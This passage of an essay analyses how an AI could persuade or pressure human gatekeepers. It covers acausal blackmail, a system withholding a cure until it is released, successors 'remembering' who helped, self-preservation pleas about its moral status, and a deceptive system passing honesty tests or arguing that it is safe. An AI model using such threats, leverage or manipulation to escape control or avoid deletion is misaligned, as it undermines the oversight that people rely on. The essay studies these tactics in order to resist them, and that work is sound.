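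An ordinary blackmailer has to communicate the threat, but here the listener has to work it out herself. She must predict that the AI will exist, that it will want to have existed sooner, and that it will be able to punish her or copies of her that she cares about. She must also predict that it will carry out the punishment, even though this would seem to waste resources, since by then nothing it did could change how soon people had built it.

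Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI might follow a general rule of carrying out such threats, because people who foresaw the rule would help. This is possible in principle, but a person today can't predict the detailed intentions of a mind that nobody has designed. She can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who helped, or one that punishes people for giving in to blackmail. Without evidence that one of these is more likely than the others, she has no reason to obey any of them.

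A present system could still try to exploit the idea by telling an engineer that its successors will remember who helped. That would be an ordinary threat to be carried out far in the future, and she could ask for evidence that the system knows or controls what its successors will do.

### Refusing threats as a policy

People usually make threats because they expect some listeners to give in. A listener known to have a firm policy of ignoring threats removes that reason.

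Suppose a blackmailer gains 100 if she gives in and loses 10 by carrying out the threat if she doesn't. If *y* is the chance that she gives in, the threat is profitable on average when

100y > 10(1 − y)

which means that *y* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. She doesn't need to be perfectly firm to be a poor target. But if carrying out the threat costs almost nothing, or the blackmailer can bluff without losing anything, even an occasional surrender makes threats worthwhile. A superintelligence might be able to punish simulated people very cheaply.

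A policy of refusing is a better answer to Armstrong's AI than trying to work out who is a copy. An AI able to simulate the gatekeeper accurately would see that she refuses, and would gain nothing by threatening her. The policy also helps against muggers who choose their victims, such as Bostrom's, who approaches Pascal because he has heard that Pascal always maximises expected value.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only blackmailers who know about it and believe it. If a blackmailer misjudges the listener and threatens her anyway, she still has to refuse and may suffer for it. Most people would sensibly hand a wallet to a robber with a gun. But if the listener makes exceptions whenever the threatened harm is large enough, a blackmailer can just threaten something worse.

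A blackmailer can also adopt a policy of threatening everyone, whether or not they are likely to give in. If it commits to this policy first and the listener knows this, her policy of refusing no longer prevents the threat. Each side then has an incentive to commit before the other, much like Dr. Evil and his enemies racing to make copies. Nobody has a general solution to this problem, which is the main reason to doubt that ignoring threats always works against a very capable opponent.

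### Telling threats from offers

Ignoring threats is much narrower than refusing to be moved by any argument, and it shouldn't lead a listener to turn down honest offers. One way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask what the persuader would do if it knew she would never respond. If an AI would torture simulated people only to put pressure on her, its demand is a threat. If it were already running harmful simulations for another purpose and offered to stop in exchange for something, her refusal wouldn't remove its reason for running them, so accepting might be a reasonable bargain.

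A warning also passes the test. A system that tells her a bridge is about to collapse isn't threatening her, even if the news frightens her, because the bridge will collapse whether or not she listens. She should judge the warning on its evidence.

A judge who refuses an honest offer of a cure is no worse off than if the system had never spoken. About 150,000 people die every day, so a rule against considering large stakes could lead to many deaths. If a system already has a cure and withholds it until somebody releases the system, it is less clear whether this is an offer or a threat. A lifeguard who demands money before rescuing a swimmer hasn't caused the danger, but we would still call the demand extortion, because saving the swimmer is already his job. Withholding a cure looks much the same if a laboratory built the system to find cures.

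The judge can ask for the cure without releasing the system, and doctors can test the drug while the system stays confined. If the system says it can develop the cure only after it is released, the judge has no cure to test, only a promise she couldn't enforce.

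## Moral and philosophical arguments with no agreed test

There are agreed ways to test a cure or check a proof, but not to decide whether it is wrong to eat meat or whether a larger population is better than a happier one. Parts of these disputes are testable. Biologists can study whether fish feel pain, and a logician can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But people who agree on all the facts and the logic can still disagree about which premises to accept, and no experiment will settle that.

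A moral argument can also change the standard by which the listener later judges it. Suppose a persuader convinces an engineer that a weak bridge is safe. If the bridge collapses, she will know he was wrong. If he instead convinces her that lying is fine whenever it leads to a good result, and she later discovers that he lied while persuading her, she may conclude by her new principle that he did nothing wrong. The limit on Bayesian persuasion doesn't protect her either, because a change in her values can change her threshold for being persuaded.

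### A chain of attractive steps

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known puzzle comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a short version with three imaginary worlds. On its welfare scale, 100 is a very happy life and anything above zero is a life worth living.

| World | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
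|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million, plus 99 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+ | 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A. The original million are happier, and the others have lives worth living, so they would be glad to exist. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist, the total and the average are both higher, and everyone is equal. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z must be better than A.

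That last step is hard to give up. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. She would then have A again, but less money.

The same reasoning applies to more extreme worlds. Suppose we add 1,999 million people at a welfare level of 0.01 to the happy million, then set everyone's welfare at 0.1. It follows that two billion people whose lives are only just worth living would be better than a million who are very happy. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Arrhenius (*Repugnant Conclusion*, 2013), Parfit found it unacceptable and most philosophers seem to agree.

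### Accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise

The argument is valid, so a listener can't consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which she should change. Suppose she starts out 90 percent sure of each of the three premises and 95 percent sure that the conclusion is false. She could make her beliefs consistent by changing her confidence in either the conclusion or the premises. If she keeps her confidence in the premises, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 30 percent, so she must be at least 70 percent sure that the conclusion is true. If she stays 95 percent sure that the conclusion is false, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 percent, so she can be no more than about 68 percent sure of at least one of them.

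Huemer accepts the conclusion and thinks the intuition against it is unreliable. People may be imagining life in each world and asking which they would prefer, without considering how many people get to live in Z. They also can't really imagine large numbers, so a billion feels much like a million.

Most of his opponents reject a premise instead. Someone who ranks worlds by average welfare can reject the first step, since the average falls from 100 to 2. But she has to say that a world of a million people in agony at −99 is better than a world of one person at −100. Someone who rejects the second step has to say that a more equal world can be worse even when its total and average welfare are higher. Arrhenius describes a proof that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which looks very plausible, so every response to the argument has to give up something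 plausible.

It can be rational to reject an argument without finding its flaw. Huemer gives the example of Zeno's paradox. We know that things move, even if we can't say what is wrong with the argument that they don't. He suggests revising an intuition when, among other things, it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, several independent arguments count against it, and we can explain how people might have come to hold it by mistake. These criteria are sensible, but applying them takes judgement, which a persuader can also influence.

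A persuader who wanted the listener to accept the conclusion could get her to agree to each step before revealing where the steps led, and then explain why she shouldn't trust her discomfort. A persuader who wanted her to reject it could start by describing the drab lives in Z, treat the argument as proof that some premise is false, and help her find the premise she would least mind giving up. Neither would have to say anything untrue, and she might see the result as her own view because she had reasoned her way to it.

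Both could also cite experts honestly. The first could cite *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), in which 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed that an adequate theory doesn't have to avoid the conclusion. The second could say that most philosophers seem to find the conclusion unacceptable. Even the 29 had different reasons for agreeing, since some think the conclusion is true and others think it makes no sense.

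### How far AI has shifted moral judgements

Experiments on moral persuasion have used simpler questions than this. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

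The two groups were almost identical at the start. After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned towards rules by 0.90 standard deviations more than the other group, which leaned towards consequences by 0.98 more. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but because the dilemmas were the same each time, some people may just have remembered their earlier verdicts.

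The second experiment helps with that problem. After the chatbot conversations, 274 Americans, including a control group that hadn't talked to a chatbot, rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, such as legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The rule-based chatbot made people lean more towards rules, which seemed to make them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such indirect effect on support for any policy, perhaps because people disagree about what the consequences would be.

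This is some of the best evidence that a conversation can change how people judge later questions. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, but they couldn't randomly assign moral leanings, so something else about people who lean towards rules might explain why they oppose these policies.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then secretly argued for a lower rating if the person's was above five, and a higher one if it was below.

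| Direction of persuasion | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Participants found this chatbot no more or less likeable and convincing than one that avoided moral topics, which suggests that they didn't notice its aim. The main worry is that the chatbot nearly always moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test. The control ratings hardly changed on average, but high ratings could have fallen while low ratings rose, cancelling each other out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation.

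### Persuaded by the advice or by the reasons

Neither of those experiments shows whether people found the arguments convincing or just went along with the chatbot. Landes, Francis and Everett tried to find out using everyday dilemmas (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, 2026). In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300.

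In the first study, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Their answers differed by at least 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which advice they saw. It made no detectable difference whether they thought ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate had written the advice, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. Some of these people got absurd answers, such as advice that a person with lazy teammates should try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. They rated the adviser much lower than the others did, but its advice about the dilemma moved them about as much.

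The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. A bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel undervalued, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people checked whether the advice seemed good enough and deferred to it if it did.

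This is quite different from the political experiments, in which information seemed to account for most of the persuasion. The difference may arise because everybody already knows the reasons for and against keeping a promise to an uncle. Reasons might matter more in an argument the listener has never heard before, such as the one about worlds A and Z.

Asking a second AI to referee might not help. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on variants of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts shifted with how the story was told, even when the underlying conflict stayed the same. For example, the models blamed narrators more when the post mentioned that other people blamed them.

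### A persuader that is sincere and mistaken

A persuader might want only to help the listener find the truth and still be wrong. Checking whether it was lying wouldn't reveal the error, because it would believe what it said.

Ordinary training could produce such a system. A company that wanted its model to be better at ethics might have it write arguments and ask professional philosophers to grade them. Training would then favour arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not they are correct. Researchers could tell that Gemini had learned to fool its judge about mathematics because they knew the right answers, but nobody has a set of right answers for ethics.

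Suppose a panel of philosophers would reject 98 percent of the arguments for a mistaken theory. If a system drafts 1,000 of them, about 20 would pass, and if it is good at predicting the panel's verdicts, it will submit one of those. It could do this without intending to deceive, by treating the experts' likely agreement as a sign that the argument is sound, as people often do.

One proposed remedy is to train a system on questions with known answers and penalise it whenever it convinces a judge of something false. This is meant to make the system better at being right than at being convincing, but nobody knows whether the effect would extend to ethics. The system might instead learn to be careful only about questions that somebody can check. Formal proof helps only partly, because it can show that some moral principles conflict but not which one to give up.

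### Whether human values are reliable in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety and philosophy for many years, thinks that solving problems like these needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should be done. The breakthrough would have to show people the right way to reflect on their values, convincingly enough that everyone agreed.

Dai worries that human values may fail the way image classifiers do. A classifier can go badly wrong on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and people also formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations. Suppose a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, whether she ever plans to resume it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Most people have no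 settled reaction to these questions, so a persuader would have plenty of room to supply one. Keeping the game running could also be wrong, because it uses resources that might do more good elsewhere.

Even a friendly AI could exploit this weakness by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. Someone who set out to change other people's values could easily measure whether a target had adopted the intended values, and so could easily train a system to bring that about. Training a defensive system would be much harder, because it would have to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and the difference is hard to define.

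If a person's answer about the game depends on which question she heard first, it is hard to object that her values are the standard for judging everything else and so can't be mistaken. A better objection is that people can often tell when they are out of their depth, and human reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which people evolved. Instinct can also check reasoning. Someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people has good reason to trust her horror more than the theory. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Human persuaders already seem able to exploit these failures, as in cults.

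### When an AI argues for its own moral status

An AI system could argue that it matters morally for its own sake. It might say that people object to cruelty to animals because animals can suffer, regardless of what they are made of, and that the same principle should apply to machines. Or it might argue that people who aren't sure whether it can suffer should avoid the risk of making it suffer. Human philosophers also make these arguments, which don't depend on the sympathy that a pleading machine can arouse.

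A system that wanted to avoid deletion would have an interest in winning this argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Enslaved people had an interest in abolition, and they were right. Self-interest does, however, affect the value of the system's testimony. If a model trained on human writing would say "I am conscious" 90 percent of the time whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener should ignore it. The same goes for a denial if a company trained the model to deny being conscious regardless of the truth. The listener can still examine the argument, because its premises don't depend on the system's testimony.

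Many people may be open to such arguments. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of Americans gave some chance that large language models have conscious experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews surveys in which people oppose cruelty to artificial beings and give some support to basic protections, such as a right to energy or software updates, but very few support political rights for them. Describing a system as having experiences raises people's moral concern less than one might expect.

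If AI systems can suffer and people wrongly assume they can't, the harm could be enormous, because companies can run so many copies. But *AI and Consciousness* warns that granting rights indiscriminately could eventually endanger humanity. For example, if every copy of a system had a right to continued existence, the system could claim more and more computing power by duplicating itself.

The judge's task is easier if she separates two questions: whether a system deserves protection from suffering, and whether it should have power or freedom. People owe a great deal to young children but don't give them authority over adults. Even if a system convinced a judge that it could suffer, she would need further reasons to release it.

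### Reasons to keep listening

A listener could protect herself from bad moral arguments by refusing to consider any, but philosophers have proposed several ways to consider them without simply yielding to the most persuasive speaker. The most common is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. The listener goes back and forth between her general principles and her judgements about particular cases, adjusting each until they fit. No single argument can then overthrow everything she believes, and her revulsion at world Z counts as some evidence against the premises. The method is weaker if the persuader chooses which cases and principles she considers, since different selections could lead her to different stable views.

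She could also take several moral theories into account instead of acting only on the one that seems most likely. If she becomes 60 percent sure that only consequences matter, she can still give weight to the 40 percent chance that some acts are wrong whatever their results. This stops a persuader from gaining complete control of her decisions by making one theory seem slightly more likely than not. But if she maximises expected value across theories, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can decide her choice even when she thinks it very unlikely, as in Pascal's mugging. Philosophers also disagree about whether stakes can be compared across theories.

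Keeping decisions reversible helps when a human judge can't tell who is right. If a society tries out a new moral view on a small scale before acting on it permanently, it can still change its mind. This is a strong reason to be slow to hand over moral decisions to AI, a step whose merits the research group Forethought has discussed. But delay is also harmful if animals or machines are suffering in the meantime. And a decision that could be reversed may still turn out to be permanent, because people whose values have changed may no longer want to reverse it.

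The best reason to keep listening to moral arguments is that they have done a lot of good. Many people once accepted slavery as normal, and someone who always trusted her existing reactions over an unwelcome argument might never have changed her mind. Landes and colleagues, who criticize deferring to AI, also think moral advice has a place in people's lives. Otherwise there would be little point in reading books on ethics or asking a friend about a hard decision.

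We judge past moral changes by standards that those changes helped to create, so almost any successful moral movement would look like progress afterwards. Persuasive moral theories have also led people to commit atrocities. But the case against slavery drew on evidence of how enslaved people suffered and on principles that many defenders of slavery already claimed to hold, so it didn't depend only on new values. Abolitionists also had to argue it in public for decades, which gave opponents time to reply. An AI system talking to millions of people at once could change their views much faster.

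## How much weight a stronger reasoner's argument deserves

Suppose a persuader far abler than its listener gives her an argument for something she thinks unlikely. She checks it carefully and finds every step convincing. A persuader this capable might have made an argument for a false conclusion look just as good, so her failure to find a mistake may not be enough reason to accept the conclusion, even though accepting it seems reasonable.

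### When a convincing argument is no evidence

In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right until he read the rebuttals to those. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

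Alexander says Bayes' rule requires a listener to keep her prior if an argument was equally likely to convince her whether its claim was true or false. Her evidence is the fact that the argument convinced her, and in that case the likelihood ratio is 1.

Suppose she gives a claim a 10 percent chance, and the persuader could certainly convince her of it if it were true.

| Chance of convincing her if the claim were false | Likelihood ratio | What she should believe afterwards |
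|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 85% |

A more skilful speaker can deserve less weight. Suppose a clumsy speaker convinces a judge of half the true claims he argues for and 1 percent of the false ones. He is then 50 times as likely to convince her of a true claim as of a false one. For a superb speaker who convinces her of 99 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones, the ratio is only 1.1. If she thought a claim had a 10 percent chance of being true before he argued for it, his success should raise her estimate only to 11 percent. She would learn more if he failed, because he fails with 1 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, so her estimate should fall to about 1 percent.

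### The ratio in experiments

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people accept true and false answers. Students first answered 30 difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen and was allowed to invent facts.

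In the first conversation, about a question the student felt sure of, the model persuaded 84 percent of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. Students were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be persuaded when the model was right, which is enough to raise a 10 percent belief in its answer to 14 percent. On the questions students were least sure of, in the first experiment, the model succeeded 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. That difference could easily be chance, so being persuaded was roughly no evidence of whether the model was right.

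Other results also suggest low ratios. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues were a little more encouraging, because changes of at least 40 points were 2.3 times as common after a debunking as after a promotion. But a ratio of 2.3 would raise confidence in a claim only from 10 percent to 20 percent.

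In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against correct answers that students felt very sure of. Conversations changed 42 percent of the answers, while messages that only stated the wrong answer changed 17 percent, so these students would have done better without hearing the AI's reasons.

### What makes a convincing argument count for more

The surest way to raise the ratio is to let the listener check the steps. If true claims always pass her checks and 98 percent of false ones fail, the ratio is 50, because a true claim is 50 times as likely to pass as a false one. A formal proof gives a far higher ratio, no matter who wrote it.

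She could also ask the persuader to argue the other side just as hard. If both cases are equally convincing, neither should move her much. Alexander accidentally ran a version of this test when he read rival cranks. A persuader could steer her toward one answer by arguing badly for the other, so it is safer to give the other side to a second system, as in debate.

A persuader's record of honesty can raise the ratio even when she can't check any of its present argument. A persuader that argued only for what it believed, and was seldom wrong, would rarely give her a convincing case for a falsehood. But she has to know that it is honest. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation. When an AI had given correct advice four times in a row and then argued for a false answer, 96 percent of students accepted the false answer.

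The record also has to come from something other than the listener's impressions. In the experiment where students began with a confident, correct answer, those who learned the right answers along the way were talked out of theirs 67 percent of the time when the AI had a good record and 21 percent when it had a bad one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not reliably differ. Feelings of trust can even be misleading. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose more among people whom the AI had misled about a conspiracy theory than among those who had heard a debunking.

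### Keeping a belief without finding the flaw

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can keep some beliefs even when they face what he calls apparently flawless counterarguments. An argument seems flawless in this sense to someone who has spent real time on it, finds each step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. In some cases, nobody disputes Fantl's view. A trick proof that 1 = 0 doesn't make anyone doubt arithmetic, even if they never notice the division by zero. Fantl thinks people can also keep their beliefs in the face of such arguments on many controversial questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

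Clever people work hard on arguments about controversial questions, so a listener without special training should expect to meet some she can't answer. When she does, either her well-supported belief is wrong or someone has made a misleading argument she can't see through, which happens all the time. Fantl quotes another philosopher, Tom Kelly, who calls keeping the belief in this situation an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, because she keeps it out of respect for her own limitations.

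Fantl uses Bayes' rule to show how much a person's failure to find a flaw in an argument should change her mind. Suppose she starts out 95 percent sure that the argument is misleading, and sound arguments always look flawless to her. If 80 percent of misleading arguments also look flawless to her, finding no flaw should lower her confidence only to 94 percent. If just 10 percent do, it should fall to about 66 percent. So an argument should move her less if it is of a kind she judges badly. Someone who knows no statistics may be right to dismiss a statistical argument that a statistician should take seriously.

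Fantl argues that a listener who judges arguments poorly need not distrust all her own reasons, because people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. In one of his examples, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain them, but he remembers the killing, so he still knows that he did it. A listener has a similar advantage if her belief rests on evidence she judges well and the counterargument doesn't, but not if both depend on reasoning that is too hard for her.

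Another philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne, is less optimistic. Fantl discusses Ballantyne's example of someone who formed careful opinions about economics fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of newer books and articles he hasn't read. Ballantyne thinks it is rarely rational to keep one's opinions after such a discovery. Anyone talking to a superintelligence would be in a similar position, because it would have evidence they had never seen on almost any subject. Fantl's argument shows that failing to refute the system may mean little, but they still have to allow for how much more it knows. How much weight they should give its greater knowledge depends mostly on whether they can expect it to be honest.

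### The dogmatism paradox

Taken too far, this attitude leads to a paradox that Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture and Gilbert Harman later published. If someone knows that a claim is true, she knows that any evidence against it is misleading, and she should disregard evidence she knows is misleading. It seems to follow that once she knows something, she can ignore whatever she later hears against it.

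The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a driver who knows that her car is in the car park. A reliable colleague then reports seeing a tow truck take away a car just like it. She shouldn't dismiss the report on the grounds that she already knows where her car is.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and most philosophers accept this. Suppose she was 99 percent sure of her car's location, and the report is 100 times as likely if the car has gone. She should now be only about 50 percent sure. She no longer knows where her car is, so she no longer knows that the report is misleading. Roy Sorensen adds that the rule "if my car is there, evidence that it isn't is misleading" is true but useless, because once she has such evidence, she no longer knows that her car is there.

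Fantl thinks his view is compatible with this reply. The colleague's report would be surprising if the car were still there, but a convincing argument from a gifted persuader would not be surprising even if its conclusion were false, so it may leave the listener's knowledge intact.

Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could get round Harman's reply by avoiding the evidence. If she never answers the colleague's call, she keeps her knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob Beddor argues that planning to avoid counterevidence is irrational. He builds on I. J. Good's 1967 result that gathering evidence maximises expected value when doing so takes negligible resources.

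Good's result assumes that a person will use the evidence correctly, but a listener facing a superb persuader may be unable to. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are true, and the persuader can convince her of any claim 90 percent of the time, whether it is true or false. If she refuses to listen and rejects every claim, she is right about 90. If she listens and trusts her reactions, she accepts nine true claims and rejects nine false ones, so she is right about only 18. Refusing to listen is sensible for someone who knows she can't discount what she hears. If she can discount it, listening does no harm, though in this example it does no good either.

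### Choosing which expert to trust

Most people who can't judge an argument ask whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. She can ask which of them answers the other's points better, which side other experts take, who has better credentials, who has a reason to be biased, and who has been right before.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide to how far to trust them, because claims that only an expert can judge in advance often become easy to check later. An astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, and anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Similarly, a car owner can't tell which repair is needed but can see whether the car runs afterwards.

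Information about bias can also be fairly easy to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to his testimony, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong.

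If copies of an AI model always give the same answer, agreement among a million of them is no stronger evidence than one copy's answer. Different models that learned from much the same data could also share many of their errors.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's tests fail when a novice most needs them. A trained debater will look better than an expert who isn't used to debating. Both sides of a long-running dispute can usually produce people with good credentials, and each can accuse the other of bias or groupthink. Track records are also hard to interpret. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy thinks people mostly use the tests to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which helps only if they trusted the right sources to begin with.

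Levy's criticism is convincing for public controversies such as climate change, where one side may be working to confuse novices. Unlike those novices, a laboratory can test an AI system on thousands of questions with known answers and build up a far better track record for it than any human expert has. That record would be good evidence of the system's ability but much weaker evidence of its honesty on other questions, because a deceptive system that was patient enough would answer all the test questions correctly, just as an honest one would.

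### What refusing to be persuaded costs

A policy of ignoring convincing arguments protects a listener's false beliefs as well as the true ones. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird, so people there who followed the policy would reject something true. He still thinks the policy is right for most people most of the time. But he is glad that a few never adopt it, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, even though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

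A law student commenting on the essay gives a good example of stubbornness working. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law that had eloquent legal and scientific defenders. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student thinks this was the only thing Butler was right about.

The policy also depends on having a good starting belief. The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues got only 49 percent of the original questions right. On the questions they were least sure of, their accuracy was 51 percent before talking to the AI and 47 percent afterwards. Refusing to listen would have saved them from some false arguments, but they would still have done about as well as if they had guessed.

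A listener who ignores every argument also loses the help she needed from an honest adviser who knows the answers. Suppose she would answer 70 percent of questions correctly on her own, an honest superintelligence would answer 95 percent correctly, and a hostile one would always steer her wrong. Following a superintelligence's advice then improves her chance of being right only if she is more than 74 percent sure that it is honest. If she were right only half the time on her own, the threshold would be 53 percent. She should demand more confidence when a mistake could be disastrous, because a hostile adviser would choose the errors that did the most damage.

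She can follow different policies in different fields. Alexander ignores arguments only in fields where he knows little and false arguments are notoriously convincing. He compares this to the caution of doctors, who wait for repeated studies and reviews by specialist bodies before adopting an exciting new treatment. Waiting delays the benefits if the treatment works, but it allows time to gather evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the treatment's first advocate was.

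### Talking a sceptic out of a view

Suppose a superintelligence tries to change the mind of a man who is convinced that superintelligent AI will probably destroy humanity. It uses only conversation, without bribes, threats or tampering with his brain. Either outcome can seem to count against his view. If it rationally convinces him, doom is presumably unlikely. If it can't, superintelligence is less persuasive than he feared, and he expected persuasion to be one of the ways it would gain power.

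A system might persuade a human judge that it is safe by using a bad argument that he can't see through, or a valid one built on carefully selected facts. If he already believes that a dangerous system could be extremely persuasive, being persuaded gives him hardly any evidence that this one is safe.

If a system convinces a judge that it is safe, that could be evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose the judge initially gives the system a 10 percent chance of being safe. A dangerous system, willing to use any argument that works, would convince him 95 percent of the time. A safe one that used only arguments he could properly check would convince him 60 percent of the time. If he is convinced, he should lower his estimate to about 7 percent. He would have to decide this beforehand, because once convinced, he would probably see no reason to do the calculation.

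He should give more weight to what the system does. If for a year it had clearly been able to destroy humanity but had harmed no one, he could observe that without relying on its arguments. He would still have to consider whether it had a reason to wait.

If the system failed, we wouldn't learn much from that either. He might have decided in advance not to change his mind, in which case the result would mostly reflect that decision. A system that couldn't persuade one determined critic might still persuade many other people, or gain power without persuading anyone.

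## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If a system can't persuade one determined critic, that critic may be unusually stubborn, or there may be a limit to how far talking can persuade anyone. If persuasion is like noughts and crosses, which people can easily learn to play perfectly, the best human persuaders are already close to the limit, and a superintelligence would mainly be faster and cheaper. If it is like chess, a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than any human.

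### Levels of persuasive ability

Linch, writing for Forethought, divides persuasive ability into rough levels. The first is a typical person, and the next is a typical professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat at work. Above them are the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be better than the best humans, but it wouldn't need a cognitive exploit or an argument that nobody could resist to reach that level.

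Linch places mid-2026 AI systems between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in short experimental text conversations. Linch ranks them lower, between typical people and professionals, at persuasion in the wider world, which includes building relationships and movements.

The range of human persuasive ability is one reason to expect that higher levels are possible. Individual human persuaders hardly differed in the 14-minute chats run by Hackenburg and colleagues, but political careers differ enormously, and a small advantage can compound. Suppose a politician must win over ten people in turn, any of whom could end her rise. If she has a 60 percent chance with each, she wins over all ten 0.6 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance, she succeeds 11 percent of the time, about 18 times as often.

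Luck matters too. Lenin spent years in exile before a war gave him his opening, and few people remember the equally gifted agitators who never got one. So judging by famous careers probably leads us to overestimate what skill can achieve on demand. But an AI system could also wait for an opening, or support dozens of human allies and drop those who failed.

### Advantages besides better arguments

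Ten thousand copies of an AI model could hold as many conversations in fifteen minutes as a typical canvasser in the donation experiment had held in a career, and its developer could train the next version on all of them. Copies can also coordinate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that AI systems could target a person, her allies and most of the information she sees. If she asked a colleague for a second opinion, she might hear the same persuader's view again.

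*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder 2026) argues that even a completely honest AI could be superhumanly persuasive, because it could find more deals that benefit both sides. Its example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and gave senators places they valued more. He gained influence in return, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

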